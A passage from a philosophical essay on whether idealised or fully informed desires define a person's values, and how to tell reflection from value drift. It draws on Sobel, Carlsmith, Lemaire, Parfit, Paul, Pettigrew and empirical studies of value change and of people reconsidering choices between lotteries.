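Sobel's defence of informed desires also answers the watch argument, because facts about what an option would be like exist before anyone idealises, although they aren't facts about value. A desire based on a mistaken picture is not really for the option, "but rather for the option as it is falsely imagined to be". Sobel thinks this is what people mean when they say they didn't "really want" something that disappointed them. He also doubts that subjectivists appeal to a fully informed self to get the answers they want, because that self's wishes are so hard to discover.

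Sobel rejects the fifth premise as well. If every actual desire had authority, so would desires that people have disowned, such as the craving of Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Counting those desires would be a strange way to connect people's good with what matters to them. People also don't usually find a new pleasure alien just because they hadn't wanted it before. A parent who tells a child "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own tastes.

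Sobel's rationale works better for removing desires than for adding them. Suppose a man wants to own a vineyard because he pictures long lunches under the vines, and has never thought about frost, debt or pesticides. The vineyard he wants doesn't exist, so he gives up little of his own when he stops wanting it. Suppose accurate information would also make him want to keep bees, which he has never considered. He would then want beekeeping as it really is, but he doesn't want it yet. The rationale also supports only giving people information. It gives no reason to make them calmer or their desires more coherent if they already know what their options are like.

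In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch stands by his challenge and still complains that philosophers who base value on people's responses rarely let all the responses count. A critic could press this complaint against Sobel by asking why accuracy should give a desire authority. Sobel's answer is that it is a virtue in a desire to respond to the true nature of its object. The critic could agree and still wonder why this virtue should matter more than, say, how long the desire has lasted or whether the person approves of it.

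In his original paper, Enoch also put the challenge to philosophers who don't idealise but count only some of a person's actual desires, such as those the person most identifies with. Anyone who gives endorsed values more weight than passing urges must therefore answer it too. Watson's distinction between valuing something and merely wanting it is one answer.

### The comparison with colour

Jurjako defends idealisation by comparing value with colour. There is respectable evidence that an object's colour depends on how viewers respond to it. Different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical to a normal observer, and hues form a circle, with purple leading back to red, although wavelengths form a line. On one view, a car is red because it tends to cause a certain experience in people with normal vision under normal conditions. Yet someone who sees the car under an orange street lamp has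 good reason to wait for daylight before judging its colour. Daylight improves their response and so helps them learn what colour the car is, even though its colour is a fact about responses.

Enoch's argument therefore requires a stronger kind of independence than the watch example supports. The car's colour must be independent of the judgement someone makes under the street lamp, or that judgement couldn't be wrong, but it can still depend on how people would respond in daylight. Jurjako gives a parallel account of reasons: a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if they would be disposed to do it on the basis of that fact when rational.

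Jurjako also denies that ordinary thinking assumes independent values. He argues that it assumes only that people can be mistaken about their reasons. He cites a 2013 study by Jennifer Wright and colleagues in which about 60% of participants classed stem cell research, assisted suicide and early abortion as moral issues. Most still thought disagreements about them were matters of personal opinion.

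If value depends on responses in the way Jurjako describes, then ideal conditions are part of what value is, and he doesn't need a separate argument for them. But this makes it important to have good grounds for the account itself. In *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, Sun (2026) says Jurjako should do more to provide them.

Even if the analogy shows that idealising can make sense, it doesn't show which conditions are ideal. Daylight is an obvious choice for colour, and Jurjako suggests this is because people most reliably recognise objects by their colour in daylight. No choice is as obvious for values, since people disagree even about whether they recognise a wrong better when calm or when outraged.

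### Galaxy Joe

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith makes the choice of conditions harder by imagining a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows the ordinary Joe his ideal world, which is full of tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light between them in enormously complex patterns. The machines are computing something the ordinary Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz, but admits it isn't really conscious. The ordinary Joe can create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake.

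Ordinary Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process, but he has to decide now whether that process revealed something precious or produced a stranger. He can't compare galaxy Joe's values with his own true values, because the theory Carlsmith is examining defines a person's true values as the ones their idealised self would have. The theory therefore needs another way to pick out the right idealisation procedure, and Carlsmith considers three.

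The idealising procedure might be right for everybody, whatever their attitudes. Full information is the most promising candidate, since people who have it aren't missing any facts. But it may settle too little. If people can't work out what to want for its own sake from the facts they have now, more facts may not help. For example, a man torn between loyalty to his brother and telling the truth in court could know everything about the case and still be torn.

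The order in which people learn things may also matter. Carlsmith describes a man meeting a woman who loves the Stoics and is interested in cryptocurrency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met someone else first, he might have come to value different things. Two galaxy Joes could likewise know all the same facts and want different worlds. In Freivogel's simulations, too, one starting point could lead to several equilibria.

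To get a more definite answer, one could add requirements such as empathy, vivid imagination or a calm mood. But facts alone don't show that these are improvements, so each addition brings in a value judgement. One suggestion is to use whatever form of reflective equilibrium works in fields with right answers, such as physics. Carlsmith asks why a method trusted for its accuracy should govern a subject that, on this theory, has no independent truth to get right.

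Carlsmith is also bothered by the distance between himself and his idealised self. Someone deciding whether to put down the family dog wouldn't normally ask what the dog would want if it had a brain the size of a galaxy. It would be stranger still to give such a being authority over what an ant should value. Carlsmith wonders why the human case should be different, though he doesn't offer this as a precise objection.

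A second option is to use the procedure that the person endorses now. This gives them some control over the result and matches the standard of authorisation. But people have conflicting attitudes about procedures. Someone designing a parliament of their own moral views might do it differently depending on the weather, their breakfast or the books they had been reading. Even if they clearly favoured one procedure, Carlsmith sees no obvious reason why their opinions about procedures should overrule everything else they care about.

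This option also puts those opinions beyond criticism. Some people would endorse a procedure that fixed their beliefs before they had learned very much. Objecting that they wouldn't choose this procedure if they were better informed means judging their present attitudes by their idealised ones.

The third option is to let the idealised self choose the procedure, which is circular. Carlsmith compares it to defining the best voting system as the one that would win under the best voting system. One could instead accept any procedure that the self it produces would approve of, but Carlsmith considers this test too easy to pass. Even brainwashing can win its victim's approval.

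### Living without a single right procedure

These difficulties would matter less if all reasonable procedures led to much the same values. Carlsmith treats whether they would as an empirical question. Replying to a reader, he guessed that the results of a person's reflection would be fairly sensitive to where it started.

If a person's idealised selves differ, they may still agree on some things. If none of the plausible ones would want to torture cats, the person has good reason to think that torturing cats would be a mistake. Similarly, people who can't agree on a voting system may all reject one under which everybody loses. A person could also reasonably believe that any of these selves would create a better world than the person would by acting without further thought. Idealised answers could then have authority over some choices, but they might not help someone choose between the worlds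 that two different idealised selves would create.

Carlsmith thinks people can treat their hypothetical selves as only advisors, even if those selves all agree. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend can reject both this self and the procedure that produced it, because "Your counterfactual self does not bind you". He would want to know what a civilisation of his idealised selves came to value, but he would trust them less the more alien they became.

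Carlsmith supports this with a puzzle about someone who already has full information. Suppose people should do whatever they would do if fully informed, and a fully informed woman asks herself what to do. On this view, she should do whatever she would do in exactly her situation, which doesn't help because she hasn't decided yet. At some point she has to make a choice rather than work out what someone else would choose. Carlsmith notes that theories based on desires may avoid the puzzle, since desires can arise without anyone choosing them.

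Choosing an advisor without a standard for choosing may seem arbitrary, and Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary. A reader objected that nobody can survey their possible advisors from a neutral position, because who they listen to depends on who they already are. That seems right, but it is a less serious problem for someone who wants an answer that expresses their own values, because they don't need a neutral position and their present values are a natural place to start.

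### Counting only present attitudes

Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked how different its roles in a subjectivist theory can be. Lemaire (2016) explains the distinction in *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being*. Many subjectivists hold that something is good for a person if they would value it under ideal conditions. Dorsey objects that the person may not actually care about it, so he requires them to value it now. He still uses idealisation, but to explain what valuing is. On his account, people value something only if they would still favour it after fully considering what it might be like. They must also be disposed to keep that attitude if their attitudes were minimally coherent, because it can be unclear what people with conflicting attitudes value.

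Dorsey therefore uses idealisation to find out what people already value. This makes his theory unusually useful for judging whether an idealised answer is faithful. The theory would count against the man's desire for a vineyard, but it wouldn't imply that he values beekeeping.

Lemaire thinks even this gives too much authority to idealised attitudes. He imagines a young man who longs to become a philosopher but doesn't understand what the career involves. If anyone tries to explain, he gets annoyed and refuses to believe them. If he did understand, he would lose interest and want to be a political activist, an idea that doesn't appeal to him now. The three theories give different verdicts on what is good for him at present:

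| Theory | A career in philosophy | A career in political activism |
|---|---|---|
| Sobel | Not good for him | Good for him |
| Dorsey | Not good for him | Not good for him |
| Lemaire | Good for him | Not good for him |

Lemaire's verdicts follow from two requirements. The first is that something can be good for a person only if it would matter to them, as they actually are, when they considered it. The second is that anything that does matter to a person is good for them, even if it will eventually disappoint them. He thinks subjectivists who dislike paternalism should accept both, because it would be wrong to treat the young man's enthusiasm as irrelevant.

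Lemaire also thinks that full information would spoil some of the things it is supposed to evaluate. Part of the pleasure of learning about wine is being surprised by it and growing out of one's early favourites. Part of what is good about the beginning of a love affair is not yet knowing the other person. He considers it harsh to conclude that the first music or people someone loved were never good for them because they later moved on.

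Lemaire argues that this view still leaves room to criticise people's desires, which can conflict, be hard to satisfy, or rest on ignorance that is likely to lead to disappointment. The young man would probably do better with different desires, but he would be giving up something good to get something better, and he should take that loss into account. So Lemaire agrees with Sobel that people can criticise desires from the inside by asking whether those desires would survive better information, but he denies that the improved desires determine what is good for the person now.

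Lemaire's argument from paternalism is less convincing than his examples. The fact that it is the young man's life and his decision could explain why others shouldn't ignore his enthusiasm. Lemaire replies that respect would hardly require people to take into account something that isn't good for him. But people often respect a friend's decision to keep smoking without thinking that smoking is good for the friend. Lemaire's case is stronger as a claim about what the young man values. The young man values philosophy now, perhaps foolishly, and an answer that left this out would miss something he cares about.

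### Wants shaped by oppression

Adaptive preferences are wants shaped by oppression or a lack of options, and they are a common reason to think idealisation is necessary. A much-discussed example is a deferential wife who buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career. She is happy, and gives her own friendships and preferences little weight. If only her actual attitudes count, her life may seem to be going as well as it could. Someone who favours idealisation can say that she would want more for herself if she were fully informed, or if she had grown up with more freedom.

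The wife may have full information, including about how other women live, and still prefer her own life. To get a different answer, one may have to imagine her without the influence of her upbringing. But everybody's upbringing and circumstances influence what they want. A dancer who injures her knee and comes to love teaching has adapted to having fewer options, and few people would want to correct her preference. Anyone who treats the wife's preferences differently has already judged that her situation is unjust or bad for her. They then seem to have chosen the idealisation to fit that judgement, as Enoch suspected.

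In *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020), Lemaire returns to the problem and argues that adaptive preferences count against idealisation. He thinks it is a mistake to erase or replace them by appealing to what people would want if they were autonomous. He also argues that a theory based on actual attitudes can explain why the well-being of people with such preferences shouldn't be limited to satisfying them.

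Lemaire's earlier paper suggests a possible explanation. The wife's present wants count, but she could acquire others that would make her life better, and that improvement can be weighed against the drawbacks of changing. A critic may reply that her situation is already bad, however well it suits her present wants. Lemaire can agree that her husband treats her unjustly, since his theory allows moral criticism that doesn't depend on her well-being. But he can't say that she is badly off now simply because a freer version of her would be dissatisfied.

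People who seem content with bad treatment don't always have adaptive preferences. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of opinions about a woman who endures domestic violence, distinguishes two kinds of theory about such cases. Some theorists think women who accept abuse are irrational, lack autonomy or act against their own identity. Others think accepting it can be a sound response to the available alternatives.

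What an idealised answer can show depends on whether the question changes the person or only her options. Suppose a woman stays with a violent husband because she would lose her children and home if she left. If someone asked what she would do if she had money and a safe place to take the children, she might say at once that she would leave. That answer expresses what she values now, because the question changes only her options.

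The deferential wife might understand a similar offer and turn it down. Others should be careful about assuming they know better. Disabled people know far more than others about what their lives are like, yet people sometimes suspect that those who are happy have merely lowered their expectations. Even if the wife would be better off with more independence, it doesn't follow that she secretly wants it. Her friends can argue that she deserves more choices, and help her get them, without claiming to speak for her values.

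## Telling better understanding from a change of values

Suppose the deferential wife comes to want more for herself. She may say she has finally understood how much her friendships meant to her, while her husband complains that her friends have turned her into somebody else. Both descriptions fit what she now does, so anyone who treats her new values as an expression of her old ones has to choose between the two descriptions.

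### Four ways to stop wanting something

A woman used to give money every month to an orphanage abroad, but ten years later she no longer does. She may have learned that the director was stealing it. In that case, she has corrected a belief and still wants to help children as much as before. Or she may have noticed that "helping children" had meant two things to her, keeping them fed and keeping them with their families, and that the orphanage did the first at the expense of the second. In that case, she better understands a value she already held.

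She may also have set out to change her values. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and can't understand why anyone values frivolity. Yet he would like to be a little less serious, and he expects that spending time with his friend Gail will make his preferences more like hers. Giang's final ends would change, but deliberately and with his approval.

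The remaining possibility is value drift, a change in values that her earlier self would not accept as a correction. Suppose she moved to a wealthy suburb where her new friends found charity embarrassing, and she gradually stopped caring about children she would never meet. No fact or argument persuaded her, and her earlier self would have been dismayed.

Values can also drift for the better. A man who grew up despising foreigners may come to like them after years of working beside them, even though he would once have rejected every reason to like them.

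### The Russian who distrusted his older self

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a famous case of someone who expects his values to drift. Beck (1989) quotes and criticises it in *Parfit and the Russians*. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as his "corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to revoke the document, and she refuses.

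Parfit approves of her refusal. He thinks a person's connection to their earlier self is a matter of degree, and depends on things like shared memories, intentions and character. If the connection is weak enough, we can speak of a new self. The wife made her promise to the young man, so the middle-aged one can't release her from it, just as nobody can release her from a promise to someone who has died.

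Beck objects that Parfit also says people can't bind anyone else by a promise. If the middle-aged man is a new self, the young one has given away somebody else's inheritance. The wife has presumably changed over 20 years too, so her own promise may no longer bind her. Her husband has given up socialism but kept some of his memories, projects and traits, so he may still have some right to release her. A defender of Parfit could answer that a legal document, not a promise, commits the older man. That would explain how the young man can bind the older one, but not why the young man's values should prevail.

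The older man's request doesn't by itself show that his values have changed. He might have discovered that peasants on neighbouring estates lost their new land to moneylenders within two years. He might have realised that he had always cared most about the peasants' independence, which a village trust would protect better than separate plots. Or he might just have come to enjoy being rich. His wife's promise requires her to refuse in all three cases. If she wants to be faithful to the young man's values rather than his instructions, she should ask whether the young man would have accepted the older man's reasons.

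That question is harder if the older man has read conservative philosophers and now thinks that sudden gifts of land destroy a society. His younger self might have dismissed any such argument as a sign of corruption. But if a person's advance refusal always settled the matter, no dogmatist could correct a mistake. So the wife has to imagine the young man giving the argument a fair hearing, which already idealises him slightly.

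Pettigrew describes a milder version of the case. Fernando can irrevocably commit 10% of his pension to effective charities, and he would like to, although he knows that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Unlike the young Russian, who despises the man he may become, Fernando may sympathise with his older self. He could regard the change as drift and still decide not to prevent it.

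### A novel that turns altruists into egoists

The Russian's love of comfort would give his younger self no reason to change his mind. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith imagines an influence that is harder to classify. A novel regularly convinces its readers to become egoists, and an altruist learns to her dismay that it would convince her too. Her idealised self will have read it, if that self has read every book. The novel contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors, and although she might now call it brainwashing, she would call it a revelation after reading it.

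Carlsmith considers a test for telling persuasion from manipulation, which came up in discussion with Carl Shulman. It counts against a technique if it could have convinced someone of anything. A spellbinding orator who could make the altruist believe any doctrine would fail this test. The novel might pass, because it may work only for egoism. But people would have grown attached to a different home town just as easily, and we don't usually call that manipulation. We usually distrust an all-purpose persuader because their success has nothing to do with the truth, but that reason doesn't apply if there is no independent truth about what to value.

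It would help to know how the novel works. Perhaps it shows that much apparent generosity is a wish for admiration, and the altruist recognises this in herself. She would then have learned something about her motives that she could accept now, although it wouldn't follow that she should stop caring about other people. Or perhaps its selfish characters are always witty and its generous ones always dull. If a friend warned her of this, she could reply that generosity from dull people still helps those in need.

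She might therefore ask the friend to summarise the novel's reasons before she reads it. But a summary might leave out something important, since Denny needed vivid imagination rather than new facts to prefer the charity to the piano. If vividness can improve his judgement, an egoist can claim that it would also improve the altruist's.

In Carlsmith's other example, the distinction is even harder to draw. People who spend time in machines that induce bliss come to regard this bliss as the highest good, because the machines send such strong reward signals to their brains. The effect resembles addiction, but travel, fine food and romantic love work on the brain in a similar way. Someone who has never felt such bliss can't easily tell whether the users have learned how good it is or have lost their judgement.

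### Experiences that teach and change at once

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices of this kind. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it gives someone knowledge they could not have gained without it, such as the taste of a fruit that is new to them, and personally transformative if it changes their core preferences or their sense of who they are. Becoming a parent can be transformative in both ways.

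A childless woman may try to decide whether to have a child by comparing what her life would be like either way. Paul argues that she can't make this comparison, because she won't know what being a parent is like for her until she becomes one. By then her preferences may have changed, so even an accurate forecast wouldn't tell her whether to decide by her present preferences or her later ones. Paul concludes that people can't make such choices rationally in the way they usually suppose, but can instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become.

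Her idealised self would face the same problem as the advisor who had to compare the convent with the city, because the experience that informed her would also change her.

A decision theorist could object that this is ordinary uncertainty. The woman can list the ways parenthood might turn out for her and use the reports of similar people to estimate how likely each one is. Paul replies that she would then be deciding an intimate matter by statistics about others instead of from her own point of view. The objection seems right that she can choose rationally this way. But Paul's reply still matters for faithfulness, because a forecast that she will probably be glad doesn't show whether that gladness would express anything she values now.

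Pettigrew's example of Deborah shows that being glad of a choice later can prove little. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around the age of 40. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that particular child so much that she wouldn't prefer to have had the healthier one. She would then be glad she hadn't waited, even though everything she values now favours waiting.

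In a later paper, Pettigrew discusses a similar worry that Paul raised with Cass Sunstein about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. One proposed test is whether people judge the nudge legitimate afterwards. But if the nudge led them into an experience that changed their values, they may approve of it only because of that change.

### Working towards a value one cannot yet see

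Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often work gradually towards new values, rather than acquiring them all at once as Paul's parent seems to. A student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate classical music doesn't yet see what is good about it. She may need the promise of chocolate to get through a symphony, but she doesn't regard the chocolate as her real reason for listening, and she knows her present idea of the music's value is inadequate. Callard calls her reasons proleptic, meaning that she acts on them in anticipation of a better reason she hopes to grasp later.

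An obvious objection poses a dilemma. If the student's present values already support loving music, she is only working out what she valued all along. If they don't, the new value comes from outside, and it is hard to see how she could have given it to herself. Callard replies that the objection wrongly assumes the later self must get its authority from the earlier one. The aspirant works to change herself, but she takes her standard from the person she is trying to become, because that person will understand the value better.

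Callard replies by explaining how someone can act for a value they only partly grasp. This doesn't show that the value is worth acquiring, since a recruit to a cult may also look up to the person he hopes to become. The case that the change is faithful to the student's own values is stronger because she already regards her indifference to music as a shortcoming. She can accept the change in advance as a correction, even though she can't yet state the reasons for it. But she accepts only a change toward the value she was reaching for, so if she ends up caring mainly about being seen at concerts, her values have drifted.

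### Giving every self a vote

Pettigrew's interest in these questions is partly personal. He had struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that his values might change if he did. His solution is to treat himself as Pettigrew later put it, as "a collective, an aggregate of different selves with different values". According to Pettigrew's rule, a person should use their present beliefs about what will happen, but average the utilities of their past, present and future selves:

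value of an option = Σ p(s) × [w₁u₁(s) + w₂u₂(s) + … + wₙuₙ(s)]

Here p(s) is how likely the person now thinks outcome s is if they choose the option, u₁ to uₙ are the utilities that their various selves give to s, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights of those selves, which add up to 1.

One of his characters, Aneri, has to choose between becoming a conservation officer and joining the police. She values self-direction almost as much as conformity, so the conservation job suits her better now. Police work would probably lead her to value conformity more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her today. Suppose she gives her past selves no weight and is certain how her values would develop. The utilities below are invented.

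| | Present self's utility | Future self's utility | Value with equal weights | Value with 20% present, 80% future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 7 | 7 | **7** | 7 |
| Police | 4 | 8 | 6 | **7.2** |

Aneri should join the police if her present self gets less than a quarter of the weight. If she is only 90% sure that police work would change her values, and would still give it a 4 if they didn't change, the threshold falls to a sixth. Both selves must also use the same scale for their numbers, a difficult assumption that Pettigrew spends a chapter on.

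Pettigrew considers the objection that his rule can give different answers depending on how finely someone divides up the outcomes. Each self's utility for a broad outcome like "joining the police" includes that self's guesses about how the job would turn out. Averaging these utilities therefore brings in other selves' beliefs, although the rule is supposed to use only Aneri's present ones. He replies that she should apply the rule to outcomes that specify everything any of her selves cares about, leaving them nothing to guess. This removes the inconsistency, but few people could describe their futures in such detail.

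The rule can separate drift from learning only if the weights already reflect the difference, though it isn't meant to separate them. If the altruist gives equal weight to the egoist she would become, that egoist helps decide whether she reads the novel. She could give the egoist almost no weight because she thinks the novel would corrupt her, but then she has already decided that the change would be drift. Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to how people should set the weights.

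### A theorem about refining one's values

If someone could be sure that reflection would only clarify what they already valued, they would have good reason to reflect before acting. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a version of this claim. They begin with an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both want it. Any gain for one seems to be a loss for the other. On reflection, the arborist realises that he mainly wants the seeds and the baker that he mainly wants the rind, so they can divide the orange and each get what he cares about.

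In the model, a person refines an option A by distinguishing two more specific ways of carrying it out, A₁ and A₂. They don't know beforehand what utilities they will give to these, u₁ and u₂. They also don't know what probability q they will give to A₁, assuming that they do A. The theorem needs each version to have some chance of being the one they carry out, and it needs two further conditions:

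- Reflection principle: U(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]. The person's present utility for A equals the utility they expect it to have, on average, after refinement.
- Refinement uncertainty: there is some chance that u₁ and u₂ will differ.

If A is one of the person's best present options, the expected utility of their best option after refining A is strictly higher than U(A). Refining first lets them choose the better of A's two versions, instead of getting the weighted average of the two versions' utilities by acting at once. The larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and it is greater if they differ.

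Suppose a woman gives a utility of 10 to donating to charity. She suspects that either local or overseas giving would be worth 14 to her and the other 6, but she doesn't know which is which. If she donated now, she would be equally likely to choose either, so donating would be worth 10 on average. If reflection would tell her which she prefers, donating after reflection would be worth 14.

Reflection also takes time and effort. London and Mohseni show that if each further refinement brings a smaller expected gain, a person should continue as long as the next gain is at least as large as the time and effort it takes. If the gains are 4, 2 and 1, and the time and effort count as 1.5 each time, the woman should refine her options twice and then stop. Refinement can also remove a conflict between values without weighing them against each other, for example if she finds a way of telling the truth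 that is also kind, but she may not find one.

The reflection principle excludes drift that the person can foresee. If the altruist now assigns a utility of 10 to helping strangers but expects to assign it only 2 after reading the novel, she violates the principle and the theorem doesn't apply. She could satisfy it by lowering her present utility to 2, but that makes sense only if she already trusts the judgement she expects to have after reading the novel.

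The principle allows values to drift in an unpredictable direction. For example, a pill could make the woman value local giving at 14 and overseas giving at 6, or the reverse, with equal probability. Her average for each is still 10, and the theorem still implies an expected gain of 4. But the pill would teach her nothing, and the gain exists only by the standards it would give her.

London and Mohseni exclude such cases by setting aside transformative experiences and saying that the model represents only "more precise specification of commitments that an agent already endorses". The theorem is therefore a good argument for clarifying one's values, but it can't show that a particular process of reflection only clarifies them.

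### How much people expect to change

People could guard against drift more easily if they could predict it. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) argued that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change. Its studies involved more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a French television programme.

In the study of values, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten values, such as success and security. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. People predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older remembered over the past one. The gap shrank with age but was still clear among people over 50.

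Another study suggested that this mistake leads people to overpay. On average, people said they would pay $129 today to see their current favourite band play in ten years, while others said they would pay only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago play in the coming week.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers had no data on how much anyone's values actually changed, so people might have exaggerated their past changes instead of underestimating future ones. He also pointed out that someone who expects to change but doesn't know in which direction may sensibly give their present rating as their prediction. He thought the concert comparison was unfair too, because fans of an old favourite may have seen it many times or disliked its later albums.

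Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated these criticisms. When they asked 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change as a person, without asking in what direction, the gap remained. They also compared their results on personality with a survey of 3,808 Americans who were tested twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the figure was 0.52 for the Americans tested twice, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change, which suggests that the predictions were wrong and the memories about right. But the two studies used different questionnaires. People's answers also vary from week to week, which adds to the difference between two tests taken years apart but not to the difference between a present rating and a prediction made in the same sitting.

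Later researchers disagreed even when they had predictions and outcomes for the same people. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, compared predicted and actual changes in life satisfaction in the American survey and found that people predicted too little change on average. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, found a similar pattern among 2,390 people from the same survey, whose life satisfaction moved by an average of 0.97 points on an 11-point scale, against a predicted 0.82. But only 36% had predicted too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% had predicted too much. When Busseri and Harris took direction into account, people had expected too much improvement on average. These findings can both be right, because people can underestimate how much their life satisfaction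 will change and still overestimate how much it will improve, but neither finding is about values.

The illusion may not be universal. Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, asked 82 British and 135 Chinese students about the same ten values. The British students remembered an average change of 1.61 points over the past decade and predicted 1.09 for the next. The Chinese students remembered 1.18 and predicted 1.10. The groups differed mainly in how much change they remembered, so a gap between remembered and predicted change isn't always a sign of poor forecasting. The students were also about 20, so many were comparing themselves with who they were at about ten.

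Some predictions of stability may also be well founded. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, young adults thought they had become more open and extraverted but didn't expect this to continue, which matches how these traits typically develop. However, in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) found that 887 Americans rated personality as changing less over a lifetime than almost anything else on a list that included health, income and self-esteem. Data from nearly 167,000 people showed that personality changes about as much as many of the other items, and more than some.

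### How much values change over the years

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, tracked the values of 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. They compared how each person ranked nine values at the start and at the end. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.61, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was lowest among the youngest generation, at 0.48, and highest among the baby boomers, at 0.64.

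These figures include ordinary wavering as well as lasting change. Leijen and colleagues also measured how well people kept their rank relative to one another on each value. The correlation averaged about 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. Most of the instability therefore appeared within a year, which suggests that much of it came from wavering or imprecise measurement rather than slow drift.

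*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) reports that all the broad values measured in two German samples changed up to the age of 40. Some of the change was systematic, in that people tended to care more about helping others and about security and tradition as they grew older, and less about power and success. One of the samples consisted of 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers, whom researchers followed for 18 years.

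The young Russian may therefore have been too pessimistic about middle age, although someone who rates helpfulness more highly than before won't necessarily give away an estate. The ratings also don't show why people changed. A new mother who values security more would give it the same rating whether she had noticed dangers that she would always have wanted to prevent or had come to care less about anyone outside her home.

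## Experiments in which people reconsider their own answers

Researchers can show people two of their own answers that conflict, or an answer that conflicts with a principle they accept, and ask what they want to keep. Unlike ratings taken years apart, this can show whether people accept their new answers as corrections of the old ones. The method resembles a small part of the search for reflective equilibrium, except that the researcher picks the conflicts and counts how people resolve them.

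The best-developed experiments of this kind use lotteries, because economists have an exact theory of how a rational person would choose between them. According to expected utility theory, such a person gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the lottery with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of principles, called axioms, chooses this way. People often violate the axioms, and the experiments test whether they regard their violations as mistakes.

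### Savage's change of mind

One of the first people to reconsider his choices in this way was the statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to develop the theory. The French economist Maurice Allais gave him a pair of problems like these:

- Would you rather have $1 million for certain, or a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing?
- Would you rather have an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million?

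Many people, including Savage at first, take the certain million in the first problem and the chance of $5 million in the second. But the problems differ only in an 89% chance of $1 million, which the first problem adds to both options. Under Savage's own sure-thing principle, people should ignore whatever their options have in common, so anyone who takes the certain million should also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million in the second problem. Savage changed his second choice and wrote, "I have corrected an error" (quoted in Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022, *When Choices Are Mistakes*). Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. Ending up with nothing may be worse for someone who could have had a million for certain.

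*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes early attempts to settle the matter by experiment. Kenneth MacCrimmon (1968) had business executives make choices and read arguments for and against five principles. He then talked with them for about half an hour and let them revise their choices. Most choices agreed with the principles, either from the start or after the discussion, but later researchers worried that he might have unintentionally steered the executives.

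Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) used written arguments instead of conversation, and found that people often went on violating Savage's principle after reading the case for it. In another experiment, people read arguments on both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against the principle as more convincing, yet most followed the principle in Allais's problem. It is hard to say whether they endorsed the principle or the argument against it.

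### Reconsidering a retirement plan

Benjamin and colleagues wanted people to judge the principles without hearing any arguments. They asked 596 students at Cornell University to imagine investing for retirement. All the choices came from a single decision tree. In one version, students could choose at age 35 between a risky investment and a safe one that would give them $100,000 a year in retirement. If the risky investment did well, they could choose at 50 between $150,000 a year for certain and an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. If it did badly, they could choose between $72,000 for certain and an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000.

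The researchers presented these choices in seven formats, which allowed them to test six principles:

- What might have happened doesn't matter. Someone whose investment did well should make the same choice at 50 whether or not the screen also shows what would have followed if it had done badly.
- Planning ahead doesn't matter. Someone who would take the certain $150,000 at 50 should also choose it in advance, before knowing how the investment will do.
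- Rejected options don't matter. A person's plans for age 50 should be the same whether or not they had the chance to take the safe $100,000 at 35.
- Choosing step by step doesn't matter. Someone who builds a plan one decision at a time should end up with the plan they would pick when comparing whole plans.
- Only results and their probabilities matter. If two plans lead to the same lottery, it shouldn't make a difference which decisions lead there or when the person learns the outcome.
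- Only overall probabilities matter. A 50% chance of getting a 50% chance of $225,000 is as good as a 25% chance of $225,000.

They also tested transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers plan A to plan B, and plan B to plan C, should also prefer A to C.

After the students had made all their choices, the researchers showed them pairs that conflicted and asked whether the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students who thought the choices should match could pick either one. Students could also keep both choices or reverse both. If their preferences were circular, they could rank the options or decline to. The researchers mixed in placebo prompts with the same question about choices that already matched.

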